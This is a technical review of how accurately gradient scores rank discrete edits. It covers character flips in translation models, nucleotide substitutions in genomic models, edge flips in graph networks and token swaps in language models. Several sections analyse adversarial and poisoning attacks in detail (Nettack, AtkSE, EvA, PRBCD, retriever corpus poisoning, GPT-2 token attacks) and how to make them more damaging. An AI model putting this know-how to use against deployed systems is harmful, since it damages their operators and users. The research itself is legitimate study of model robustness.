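The test included only the best-scored flip in each word. This narrows the range of scores, which usually lowers a correlation, as Rudvik and Månsson's point about measurement ranges implies. It also narrows the histogram of scores more than the histogram of real changes. Suppose each word has 100 candidate flips with independent scores, and that scores and real changes are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.6. The highest of the 100 scores then has a standard deviation of only 0.43. The real changes for the chosen flips still have a standard deviation of 0.84, because the selection affects them only through their correlation with the scores.

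Among sentences of equal length, the estimates would then be about half as spread out as the real changes, even though the two are equally spread out over all candidates. Some of the narrowing in the paper's histogram may therefore come from how the flips were selected rather than from gradient scores generally being too small.

Selection also inflates the estimates, since a flip can be chosen partly because its score is too high. In the same example, the chosen flip's score averages 2.5, while the real change averages 1.5. Differences in sentence length complicate the comparison of spreads, because the average per word is multiplied by the number of words. Length would widen the histogram of estimates more if selection made the scores too high on average, and the histogram of real changes more if curvature made them too low.

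*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, points out that the gradient score assumes that all other features stay fixed. Here the flips were made together, so all the other words changed too. This kind of attack did severe damage, lowering BLEU to 4.5 on the German test set.

The flips may have reinforced each other, because a model can often work out one misspelt word from its neighbours, but not if the neighbours are misspelt too. The real increase would then exceed the sum of the separate effects, which would widen the spread of real changes. The extra increase would be largest in long sentences, since the number of word pairs grows faster than the number of words, and this could raise the correlation. Or, once the first few flips have ruined a translation, the rest may add little, which would narrow the spread. In both cases, interactions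 that vary between sentences of similar length add scatter and lower the correlation.

The worst-case bound on the linearisation error is also 20 times larger for 20 one-hot replacements than for one, so the score may be considerably more accurate for a single flip than this test suggests. Because some influences raise the measured correlation and others lower it, the correlation within a sentence could be higher or lower than 0.61.

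### A test within each sentence

A different experiment would settle the matter. For each of many sentences, an experimenter would compute the gradient once, use it to score every possible flip, and then run the model on each flip separately to measure the real change in loss. They would compute the Spearman correlation between the scores and the real changes within each sentence, then average the correlations across sentences.

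Length and starting confidence are then the same for all the edits compared. The comparison includes low-scored flips, and no two flips interact. A sentence of 100 characters over an alphabet of 70 symbols has 6,900 flips, so 100 such sentences need 690,000 forward passes. That is far too many for routine attacks but manageable for a single study of a small model.

Some positions in a sentence may matter more than others whatever letter goes there, just as some sentences are more fragile than others. Even this average could therefore be high because the score ranks positions well, even if it can't rank the letters at any one position. Computing a further correlation for each position would measure how well it ranks letters alone.

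### Later measurements on text

Later translation studies, including one by Michel and colleagues, have used the score without publishing a correlation for it. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) call the linear approximation imperfect in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, so they run the model on the 50 tokens with the best scores at each position and keep the one with the best actual loss.

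The few figures for text classifiers all come from experiments with other aims. Ebrahimi's thesis compares two beam searches on news sentences averaging 44 characters, with an alphabet of 80 symbols. The exact search ran the model on every candidate flip, while the gradient search relied on gradient scores. After a single flip, the exact search had fooled the classifier on 59% of the sentences and the gradient search on 34%, although the gradient search had the wider beam. One flip was therefore enough for at least 59% of the sentences, and the gradient search failed to find such a flip for at least two-fifths of those. The gradient search was about 90 times faster on average, and both searches eventually fooled the classifier on every sentence.

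This comparison covers competing edits to the same text, but it counts successes and doesn't report a correlation. The result also may not hold for translation, because Ebrahimi observed much larger gradients in his translation experiments than in his classifier.

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, compared the sizes of estimated and real changes. They wanted to protect people's writing from unauthorised use as training data, by replacing one word in each text with a word that lowers the training loss, so that a model learns little from the text. They give three examples for a recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative:

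| Network | Real loss change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| After training, example 1 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| After training, example 2 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimates have the right sign, as Li and colleagues say was generally true in their experiments, but they are too small by factors of about 25, 300 and 11. The two examples after training have similar real effects, yet their estimates differ by a factor of 32. Some of this error may come from the formula they give rather than from curvature. The formula multiplies the gradient by the new word's embedding without subtracting the old one, which leaves out part of the gradient score. If the missing part is small, the loss can't be convex along these edits, because a convex loss never falls by more than its gradient score predicts.

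The closest published work to a test within each sentence comes from research on explaining classifiers. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) used several methods to estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction. They computed the Pearson correlation between methods for each input, then averaged the correlations over the inputs. The classifiers were RoBERTa transformers trained on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), sentiment (SST-2) and grammatical acceptability (CoLA).

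One of the methods, gradient × input, multiplies a word's embedding by the gradient at that word. This is a linear estimate of how much the predicted probability would drop if a zero vector replaced the embedding. Another, integrated gradients, uses a path gradient instead, averaged along a path that all the words share, from an all-zero input to the real one. The real effects came from deleting each word and rerunning the classifier, or from putting a token for an unknown word in its place. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, gives these average correlations with the effects of deletion:

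| Task | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Unknown-word token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | −0.05 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| SST-2 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| CoLA | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The gradient at the original input was almost useless for predicting which word mattered most, but averaging gradients along a path helped. Results were similar when the real effects were measured by replacing words with the unknown-word token. The predicted sizes were also wrong. For a film review reading "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the largest gradient × input value was 0.00011, while deleting a single word could change the probability by as much as 1. This is expected when a classifier is confident and its output is almost flat around the original text.

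These correlations are much lower than 0.61, but they come from a different task. Removing a word differs from setting its embedding to zero, and even the two kinds of real removal agree only partly. Harbecke and Alt also measured changes in probability instead of loss. Within one input the gradients of the two are proportional, so switching to loss would only reverse the order of the estimates, but it would make the largest real effects larger relative to the others.

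*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) ranked replacement tokens by gradient score and by real effect in a different kind of text model, the dense retriever. Dense retrievers are search systems that turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match the query. The token with the top gradient score was the best replacement 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A random pick from 32,500 tokens, the paper's example vocabulary size, would be among the ten best only 0.03% of the time. Good replacements may be harder to find by gradient in language models, since Cardoso and colleagues found that real improvements were spread almost evenly over the middle of the gradient's ranking.

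## Exhaustive tests on nucleotide sequences

Biologists have already run tests within each input on models that predict properties of DNA or RNA sequences, such as whether a sequence encodes a protein. These sequences use only four letters (A, C, G and T, with U replacing T in RNA), so a sequence of length L has 3L single substitutions. Testing all of them on a 251-letter sequence takes 753 runs of the model.

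Researchers call this exhaustive procedure in silico saturation mutagenesis, after laboratory experiments that mutate every position in a piece of DNA. It gives the actual effect of every single-nucleotide substitution on the model's output. Correlating these effects with the gradient scores one sequence at a time avoids the main weakness of the 2018 translation test.

The tests measure changes in a model's prediction, not in a loss that an attacker is trying to raise. The small alphabet also limits what they can show, because a score can do well mainly by finding the right positions when each position has only three alternatives.

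### A classifier and a model that also translates

Messenger RNAs (mRNAs) carry instructions for making proteins, while long noncoding RNAs mostly don't. In *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, Valencia and Hendrix (2023) trained networks to tell the two apart, using transcripts of up to 1,200 letters from eight mammals. One network outputs only a label. Another outputs the label and then, for an mRNA, the protein it encodes, one amino acid at a time. Its training gives extra weight to the label and the first few amino acids. The translating network classified transcripts better, with an F1 score of 0.961 against 0.911 (F1 combines missed mRNAs and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1).

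The output under test was the log-odds of the label:

S(x) = ln [ P(coding) / P(noncoding) ]

The real effect of a substitution is the change it causes in S. Since S is the margin from the two-class example, the errors here come only from curvature inside the network. Using the loss instead would either preserve or exactly reverse the order of both the scores and the real effects within a transcript, so an attacker would face the same ranking problem.

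Valencia and Hendrix compared three approximations on a validation set of 206 mRNAs and 206 noncoding RNAs. The first was the first-order Taylor approximation, which is the gradient score. The second was integrated gradients, using a path from the real sequence to one with 0.25 in all four entries at every position. The third was their own method, mutation-directed integrated gradients, which uses a different path for each new letter. For each transcript, they computed the Pearson correlation between the approximate and real effects of all 3L substitutions, then took the median over transcripts.

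They plot these medians instead of listing them, and describe the correlations as acceptable for the classifier and relatively poor for the translating model. The choice of model mattered more than the approximation, since even the best method for the translating model did substantially worse than the worst method for the classifier.

Both models were given the same transcripts, so the gap must come from what they learned or how they were built. Valencia and Hendrix suggest that more complex models may be harder to approximate. But they tuned the width and number of layers separately for each training task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning to translate.

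Noisy training doesn't explain the gap. Across five training runs of each model from different random starts, the real effects of the edits agreed much better for the translating model (median correlation between runs 0.857) than for the classifier (0.526). So the translating model had learned something stable that its gradient didn't capture.

Stop codons may be part of the explanation. RNA encodes a protein in three-letter groups called codons, and three codons (UAA, UAG and UGA) end the protein. A substitution that created a stop codon early in the coding region made the translating model much less confident that the RNA was coding. The classifier had learned relatively little about such substitutions.

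A multilinear model could recognise a codon and still have exact gradient scores for single substitutions, but neural networks usually detect patterns with thresholds. Suppose a hidden unit counts how many letters match UAA and outputs the amount by which the count exceeds 2.5. The codon UAU has two matches, so the unit is off and its gradient is zero. Changing the last letter to A raises the count to 3 and the output to 0.5, but the gradient score for this change is 0.

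### One path for many edits

Mutation-directed integrated gradients groups substitutions by their new letter, so that many of them share one path. For every substitution to G, the path starts at the real sequence x and heads towards a sequence of the same length made entirely of Gs. It stops after a fraction β of the distance, at

(1 − β)·x + β·(all G)

With β = 0.25, a position that holds A ends up with 0.75 in the entry for A and 0.25 in the entry for G. The method averages the gradient over points on this path, then subtracts the old letter's entry from the new one's, as in the ordinary score. Four paths, one for each letter, cover all 3L substitutions. The published formula also multiplies each score by β. This doesn't affect correlations, but the scores have to be divided by β before they can be read as effect sizes.

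As β approaches zero, the method becomes the plain gradient score, apart from that factor. A larger β captures more of what happens as a letter changes, but also alters the whole sequence around that letter. In a 1,000-letter transcript where a quarter of the letters are already G, the path ends at a distance of 9.7 from the original with β = 0.25 and 3.9 with β = 0.1, whereas a single substitution moves the input by only 1.4.

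Theory doesn't determine the best compromise, so Valencia and Hendrix chose the β whose scores correlated best with the real effects on the validation set. This was 0.25 for the translating model and 0.1 for the classifier. They found that the method can beat the plain gradient score, but a tuned β could hardly do worse than that score on the transcripts used to tune it, since values near zero reproduce it.

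The hidden unit that detects UAA shows how a shared path can fail. Along the edit's own path from UAU to UAA, the count rises from 2 to 3 and the unit switches on halfway, so the average gradient gives the correct effect of 0.5. On the shared path towards a sequence of As, the last letter's match increases by exactly as much as the first letter's decreases, so the count stays at 2, the unit never switches on, and the predicted effect is still zero.

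The method also saves less computation than the plain score. Valencia and Hendrix used eight points on each path, or 32 gradients per transcript, for the roughly 52,000 transcripts in their training set. This took just over a day on a graphics processor, and they estimated that exhaustive testing would take 7 to 22 times as long. Exhaustive testing would be slow, but possible for a study that only has to do it once.

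Averaging made the approximation look much better. Valencia and Hendrix divided each transcript into 25 bins and averaged the absolute effects in each bin over many transcripts. For the translating model, the resulting profiles correlated with the exact ones at 0.830 for mRNAs and 0.969 for noncoding RNAs. For the classifier, both correlations were above 0.99. A biologist looking for general patterns can use such averages, but an attacker has to choose one edit in one sequence. Valencia and Hendrix think their method is probably most reliable for the strongest effects, so this choice may be easier than the poor overall correlations suggest.

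### A more favourable result

Cells keep much of their DNA tightly packed, and the regions that are open help determine which genes are active. *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments* (Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi, 2024) tested the gradient score on a convolutional network that predicts how open a region is. The network, a modified version of AI-TAC, takes a 251-letter DNA sequence and outputs the logarithm of a measure of openness for each of 81 types of mouse immune cell.

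The test covered 9,158 regions from a chromosome held out of training. With 81 outputs per region, this gave 741,798 profiles, each covering every substitution in one sequence for one cell type. Across profiles, the Pearson correlation between gradient scores and real effects had a mean of 0.70 and a median of 0.73, and it was at least 0.6 in 87% of them.

Most of the lower correlations were in regions that the model predicted to be closed. In one example with a correlation of 0.75, some short patterns looked important from the gradient scores but not from the real effects. An attacker who trusted the scores could waste edits on such patterns.

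The raw gradient, without the old letter's entry subtracted, consistently matched the real effects less well. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely reason. The four entries at a position always sum to 1 in real DNA, so training never includes inputs where all four rise together. The gradient still has a component in that direction, which looks like noise. This component adds the same amount to all four entries of the gradient, so subtracting the old letter's entry cancels it exactly.

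Sasse and colleagues also timed both methods on ten sequences of each length. They ran 20 edited sequences at a time for the exact effects:

| Length | Exact effects (seconds) | Gradient scores (seconds) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 3.29 | 0.13 | 25× |
| 1,000 | 22.41 | 0.15 | 149× |
| 5,000 | 238.41 | 0.23 | 1,037× |
| 20,000 | 6,126.65 | 0.75 | 8,169× |

Exhaustively testing a single 251-letter sequence takes a third of a second, so there is little reason to approximate the result. At 20,000 letters, it takes ten minutes. Yuzu, an exact method that uses compressed sensing to avoid repeating work, was five to ten times faster than ordinary exhaustive testing, but it doesn't support every architecture and couldn't handle sequences longer than 2,000 letters on the hardware used to test it.

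Gradients save less computation when a model has many outputs. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (2026) points out that gradient methods require a single-number output. One forward pass of AI-TAC on an edited sequence gives the effect on all 81 cell types, but gradients need a separate backward pass for each cell type. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, gradients for all 81 cell types take about as much as 163 forward passes. Exhaustive testing takes 753 forward passes, less than five times as many.

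### Better models, worse approximations

Sasse and colleagues repeated the comparison at several stages of training. They measured the model's accuracy by the correlation between predicted and measured openness across cell types:

| Passes through the training data | Gradient scores vs real effects | Accuracy on test regions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 400 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

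The gradient score was most accurate shortly before the model reached its best performance. Models trained on less data predicted worse but were easier to approximate, with the highest agreement at 5% of the training set. Sasse and colleagues suggest that a network first learns nearly linear relationships and later learns interactions between letters. The thresholds that a network uses to represent these interactions can cause errors for single substitutions, as in the UAA example, although the interactions alone would not.

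They then trained twelve variants of the model, changing one feature in each. Replacing the smooth activation function with rectified linear units lowered the mean correlation from 0.70 to 0.61 without making the predictions worse, as would be expected if the gradient misses units that an edit would switch on. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in a group, also seems to make the gradient less informative, as the variant that used it had a correlation of 0.66. An optimiser that shrinks the network's weights during training raised the correlation to 0.82 but made the model less accurate. Accuracy and ease of approximation therefore often moved in opposite directions, although the variant with rectified linear units was harder to approximate without predicting any better.

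This agrees with the comparison between the translating model and the classifier. The two studies mainly disagree about how good an approximation has to be. Sasse and colleagues trained their baseline model from four random starting points and found that the real effects from different versions correlated at only 0.58 on average. The gradient scores of one version correlated better with its own real effects, at 0.70, so they concluded that the approximation error was within the uncertainty of the models.

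That standard makes sense for a biologist, who wants to know about DNA and has no reason to prefer one training run over another, but it is easier to meet when training is unstable. *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* (2026), a review, notes that explanations of this kind can vary between training runs even when the models predict equally well. By this standard, the gradient scores for Valencia and Hendrix's classifier would have to exceed 0.526, and those for their translating model 0.857. Valencia and Hendrix call the gradient correlations relatively poor, so the translating model's scores are unlikely to reach the higher threshold, even though that model is more reproducible and more accurate than the classifier.

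Agreement between models is also the wrong yardstick for an attacker with access to the target model, who cares only about that model's response. A correlation of 0.70 leaves about half the variance in the real effects unexplained, however much other models disagree. Disagreement between models does matter to an attacker who has to work with a substitute model. The figures for AI-TAC suggest that even exact calculations on a separately trained copy would predict the target's response less well than gradient scores from the target itself.

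### Newer sequence models

Recent evidence is less direct. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, studied models trained to predict missing letters in genomes. They replaced one letter and measured how the model's predictions changed at every other position. Across 172 yeast transfer RNAs, which fold into a shape held together by paired letters, these changes identified the pairs almost perfectly. Gradient-based versions of the measure were worse at identifying both these pairs and the matching ends of introns, the stretches that cells cut out of RNA.

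That experiment compares both measures with known biology, not with each other, so it doesn't show how well gradients predict the model's response. But a gradient that closely matched the real responses should have agreed with the biology about as well as they did. The loss of information matters because an attack on such a model would use the same gradients.

Nagai and colleagues attribute some unreliable gradients to noise and overfitting, which can make a model's output rough around a sequence even when it predicts well on new data. Sasse and colleagues' training experiment gives limited support to this explanation. Between 11 and 400 passes through the data, accuracy fell on the test regions and rose on the training regions, yet the gradient scores matched the real effects equally well. However, their model overfitted less than they had expected.

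Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas includes an 88.5-gigabyte table with a score for every possible single-letter variant of the human genome, roughly nine billion in total (Switzerland Omics, 2026). The table removes the need for gradient estimates of those variants, but it doesn't cover artificial sequences or combinations of edits. A 251-letter sequence has 753 possible single substitutions and 282,375 possible pairs.

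## Edge flips in graph networks

A graph network predicts a property of each node in a graph from the features of that node and its neighbours. In CoraML, a standard test set, the nodes are 2,810 machine-learning papers, the edges are 7,981 citations, and the task is to predict each paper's subfield. The network takes the edges as an adjacency matrix A, where A(u,v) is 1 if nodes u and v share an edge and 0 otherwise. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), each layer combines a node's features with its neighbours', so after two layers a node's output depends on nodes up to two edges away.

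An edit flips one entry, from 0 to 1 to add an edge or from 1 to 0 to remove one. The network's formula also accepts values in between, so the loss has a derivative g(u,v) with respect to each entry, and

gradient score = (1 − 2A(u,v)) · g(u,v)

The bracket is +1 for an addition and −1 for a removal. One gradient scores all 3.9 million possible flips in CoraML. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) describes a widely used attack that makes the flip with the best score and repeats until its budget runs out. Unlike a letter, an entry can change in only one way, so the score only has to rank positions.

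### Why the loss curves along a flip

Some of the curvature comes from the way a GCN scales features by the number of neighbours. Suppose a simplified network takes plain averages, and a node and its neighbours number n in total, with average feature m. Adding a neighbour with feature x changes the average by (x − m)/(n + 1), but the linear estimate is (x − m)/n. Removing a neighbour with feature x changes it by (m − x)/(n − 1), but the estimate is (m − x)/n. For a node with one neighbour, the estimate is 1.5 times the actual change for an addition and half the actual change for a removal. This error pushes additions up the ranking, most strongly at nodes with few neighbours.

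In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) plotted gradients against actual loss changes for entries of the adjacency matrix A. The match was often poor, and in two of the plots even the signs disagreed. Their attack, Nettack, therefore computes the exact effect of every candidate edge flip on a simplified GCN instead of using gradients for edges. This surrogate has no activation functions, and its outputs are Â²XW, where Â is the scaled adjacency matrix, X holds the node features and W the learned weights. The outputs are linear in each feature but not in the edges, because Â is squared and a flip also changes the scaling. Computing the exact effects is practical because a formula updates each entry of Â² in constant time after a flip.

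After Nettack edited a network of political blogs, a GCN retrained on it classified 6% of the target nodes correctly, compared with 41% after a gradient attack. On the Cora citation network, the figures were 1% and 3%. The attacks also differed in other ways, so exact scoring may not explain the whole gap.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, averaged the gradient along a path. The path starts from a graph with no edges for removals, and from one with every possible edge for additions. On three datasets, attacks with plain gradients failed on 4% to 6% of target nodes, while attacks with averaged gradients failed on at most 1%. For one target node, they also removed each nearby edge in turn to measure its effect. Most removals had little effect, but almost every edge had some importance under the plain gradient. The gradient averaged over 20 points on the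 path looked much closer to the real effects.

That comparison is visual and covers one neighbourhood. The shared paths also have the same weakness as mutation-directed integrated gradients, because they change the rest of the input along with the edge in question.

### Averaging the gradient along each flip

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, used a separate path for each flip. They studied poisoning, in which the attacker edits the graph before the victim trains a model on it. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, so they train a surrogate model and use its gradients. The budget is 5% of the number of edges, and the attacker retrains the surrogate after every flip.

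Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients of four edges as each edge's value went from 0 to 1, and found that they varied smoothly. In three plots the gradient that earlier attacks would use was above the average over the interval, and in the fourth it was below. By the integral identity, the average multiplied by the edit gives the exact effect. Using the earlier attacks' gradient instead therefore causes errors in both directions, which could change the ranking, but four examples are too few to tell how often that happens.

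Their correction, edge discrete sampling, starts with a shortlist. The attack discards flips whose gradient has the wrong sign and keeps the 64 with the largest gradients. It then estimates the average gradient for each one:

ḡ(u,v) = λ · Σ g(u,v) at A(u,v) = sλ, for s = 1, 2, …, 1/λ

With λ = 0.2, the edge takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The attack makes the flip with the highest (1 − 2A(u,v)) · ḡ(u,v). If the gradient changes at a constant rate, this estimate has one-fifth of the plain score's error, and using the midpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 instead would remove the error.

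Scoring 64 candidates at five points each would take 320 gradients. The attack reduces this to 20 by changing 16 candidates at once, which assumes that they rarely affect each other. Even if the edges were drawn at random from a graph the size of CoraML, about one batch in six would contain two edges that share a node. The best-scoring edges may well cluster around the same vulnerable nodes, which would make shared nodes more common.

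Averaging twenty gradients takes about as much computation as 60 forward passes, barely less than the 64 needed to re-check the shortlist exactly, with no linearisation error. Neither method can find a damaging flip that is missing from the plain gradient's shortlist.

Liu and colleagues tested the correction by removing it from their full attack, AtkSE. In a separate test, they removed momentum, which carries over gradients from earlier surrogates. The table shows the victim's percentage accuracy after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. GraphSAGE is another type of graph network.

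| Dataset and victim | Full attack | Without shortlist and edge averaging | Without momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 73.3 | 73.9 | 74.0 |
| Cora, GCN | 73.7 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Cora-ML, GraphSAGE | 75.4 | 75.2 | 75.5 |
| Cora-ML, GCN | 74.0 | 75.3 | 74.7 |
| Citeseer, GraphSAGE | 60.7 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 59.5 | 60.4 | 60.3 |
| Polblogs, GraphSAGE | 65.6 | 67.6 | 68.0 |
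| Polblogs, GCN | 71.5 | 72.4 | 71.8 |

The correction made the attack more damaging in seven of the eight cases, and the average gain across all eight was 0.8 percentage points. The full attack lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average, so the plain gradient was enough to do most of the damage. Several of the differences are no larger than the spread between repeated runs, which ranged from 0.3 to 1.1 points for these two versions of the attack. The test also measures damage to a different model after retraining, so it could understate how much the correction improved the estimates for the surrogate.

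### Variation between surrogate models

Momentum addresses the variation in an edge's gradient from one training run of the surrogate to another. Liu and colleagues trained the surrogate 500 times on the same graph, from different random starting weights, and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.004 for one edge and 0.007 for the other, and flipping the second edge did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so an attacker who trained only one surrogate could rank the edges in the wrong order.

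This arises because the surrogate and the victim have different weights, not because of linearisation, so an exact re-check on one surrogate can't remove it. Averaging over many surrogates reduces the variation but leaves any linearisation error they share.

Training several surrogates for every flip would multiply the attack's computing time. Momentum avoids this by adding 0.8 times the previous running total to each new gradient. After many flips, this reduces random variation about as much as averaging nine independent surrogates, if the edits have hardly changed the underlying gradients. If the gradients of the two edges vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.003, one surrogate would put them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and an average of nine would do so 2% of the time.

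Removing momentum weakened the attack by 0.9 points on average, about as much as removing the correction for linearisation error. A third component reduces gradient noise within a single surrogate. Random changes to node features with a standard deviation of only 0.001 made one edge's gradient fluctuate, so the attack averages gradients over five noisy copies of the features. This averaging improved the attack by about 0.5 points.

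### Flips with the wrong sign

If an edge flip's score has the wrong sign, a harmful flip can look useless. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a flip has a fixed size, so a gradient-based attacker can't be sure that the chosen flip will increase the loss.

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which the gradient predicts a decrease in the loss, but the loss increases. This can happen even when the loss is convex along the flip. For example, if the loss at edge value t is 0.5 − 0.1t + 0.4t², adding the edge has a gradient score of −0.1 but raises the loss by 0.3. Liu and colleagues' attack would discard this flip before averaging any gradients.

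*EvA* also shows two flips that each lower the loss separately but raise it together. In graph networks, one source of such interactions is a new path that needs both edges. Suppose u and v are far apart, and adding the edges u–w and w–v would connect them through w. In a two-layer GCN, v's features reach u only if both edges exist. The gradient at the original graph doesn't include this effect, because each edge's contribution to the new path is multiplied by the other edge's value, which is zero.

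To show that these problems aren't rare, Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled pairs of flips around nodes in CoraML. They found several examples of both problems for each node, using two losses. However, they don't report a rate, and each node has 2,809 possible edges. A wrong sign also matters little when the real effect is close to zero, which is probably where most sign errors occur.

### Evolutionary search against gradients

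EvA, the attack the paper is named after, doesn't use gradients. It keeps a population of 1,024 candidate attacks, each a complete list of edges to flip, and runs the model on every one. It then combines parts of the best lists, changes some entries at random and repeats the whole process for 500 rounds. With these default settings it evaluates about 512,000 edited graphs, although it can process many of them in one pass.

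Its main competitor, PRBCD, treats edge flips as continuous quantities, adjusts them over hundreds of gradient steps and then converts them into whole flips. Because PRBCD takes gradients at many intermediate graphs, its failures aren't direct evidence about a score computed once at the original graph.

With a budget of 10% of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, EvA reduced a GCN's accuracy to 42.0% on CoraML, 42.9% on PubMed and 58.3% on Citeseer. PRBCD reduced it to 58.5%, 55.5% and 74.3%. Across the paper's experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a much larger citation graph, PRBCD was slightly more effective at a 1% budget, reducing accuracy to 66.3% compared with 66.9% for EvA. Attacking the nodes in smaller groups lowered EvA's result to 61.1% and also helped PRBCD.

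EvA differs from PRBCD in three ways that could explain its advantage. It measures real effects instead of estimating them, it judges whole sets of flips together, and it optimises accuracy directly. PRBCD needs an objective with a gradient, so it uses the tanh-margin loss, which applies the S-shaped tanh function to the gap between the right class and the strongest wrong one. Versions of the search with different objectives help to separate these explanations. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on CoraML, which was 81.1% before any attack:

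| Attack | 2% budget | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBCD | 73.2 | 66.5 | 58.5 | 52.7 |
| Basic search, cross-entropy | 80.3 | 78.9 | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| Targeted search, cross-entropy | 76.7 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Basic search, accuracy | 69.4 | 54.0 | 48.3 | 44.4 |
| EvA (targeted search, accuracy) | 69.0 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.7 |

The targeted search concentrates its random changes on nodes that it hasn't yet caused the model to misclassify. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, as the objective, both versions of the search did worse than PRBCD at every budget, even though they measured the effect of each set of flips exactly. The search can keep increasing cross-entropy by further damaging nodes that the model already gets wrong, which wastes the budget. At a 5% budget, changing the objective to accuracy improved the basic search by 25 points.

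That improvement overstates how much of EvA's lead comes from its objective, because PRBCD doesn't use cross-entropy. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave EvA a margin-based loss instead, it did only slightly worse than with accuracy. They conclude that the objective can't be the only reason EvA beats PRBCD, and suggest that PRBCD gets stuck in local optima.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' attacks on single nodes are better evidence for joint search, since both methods used the tanh-margin loss. PRBCD did better when it could flip only one edge, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips on CoraML, PRBCD failed to change the prediction for 16 nodes, compared with 2 for EvA. If poor estimates of individual flips were the main problem, PRBCD should also have done poorly with a budget of one. Choosing one flip at a time can fail even for a pair, as their example of two flips that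 reverse each other's effects shows, although they argue that it can find the best solution for budgets of up to two.

Estimation errors may still contribute when the attack targets many nodes. EvA used more of its budget than PRBCD on nodes that the model classified confidently, where the tanh-margin loss is almost flat. If an edit moves a node's margin in the model's raw outputs from 3 to −3 at a constant rate, the gradient estimates a loss change of 0.06, but the actual change is 1.99. PRBCD's later gradients can correct some of this error, but only if its first steps move towards such edits. EvA's accuracy objective could also explain this difference, because it counts every newly misclassified node equally.

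*EvA* doesn't isolate the effect of using better estimates of how each flip changes the loss. One way to do so would be to compare two attacks that use the same loss and choose one flip at a time, one using gradient scores and the other using actual loss changes. For a single CoraML node, testing all 2,809 possible edges at each of ten steps would take 28,090 forward passes, about one-eighteenth of the number of graphs EvA evaluates by default.

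## Measurements on language-model tokens

A token can be replaced with any other token in a model's vocabulary, whereas a nucleotide has only three possible replacements. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so an attacker has about 256,000 choices at each position and nearly 2.6 million possible single replacements in a ten-token prompt.

Attackers usually run the model on only a shortlist of the possible replacement tokens. For example, an attack on GPT-2 in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) tests the 50 tokens with the best gradient scores at each position it changes, about 0.1% of the vocabulary.

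### The jump from one token to another

The embeddings of two tokens usually point in very different directions. A model never processes the points on the line between the two embeddings during training, so nothing directly keeps the loss close to linear there.

Normalisation layers can make the linear estimate wrong. Most transformers rescale each token's vector to a standard length before further processing. Suppose the old embedding a and the new embedding b have the same length r and are at right angles. Replacing a with b changes the rescaled vector by b/r − a/r, but the linear estimate, which is the derivative of x/|x| at a multiplied by b − a, is only b/r. The estimate adds the new token without removing the old one, because subtracting part of a from itself only shortens it, and rescaling undoes that.

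The missing term, −a/r, is the same for every replacement of this kind at a given position. If the rest of the network were linear, leaving this term out would distort only comparisons between positions, since each position has a different old token.

*AtP* (2024) analyses this problem for attribution patching, which applies the gradient score inside a model. Activation patching measures exactly how the output would change if one internal component, such as an attention head, behaved as it does on a different prompt. It swaps in the component's output from that prompt and reruns the rest of the model. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient. One proposed fix is to hold the rescaling factor constant when computing the gradient, which makes the estimate exact in the example above. According to the analysis, this helps when the two vectors have equal lengths or point in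 very different directions, but mostly hurts when they are close together.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether normalisation is the main cause of error in gradient estimates by fine-tuning GPT-2 Small to work without normalisation layers. On 480 prompts, they compared gradient estimates with the exact effects of swapping the whole vector at a position, just before each of the model's blocks. Before the first block, this vector is only the token's embedding plus a code for its position, so swapping it amounts to replacing the token.

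Removing normalisation didn't make the estimates more accurate. The improvement averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other non-linear parts of the transformer.

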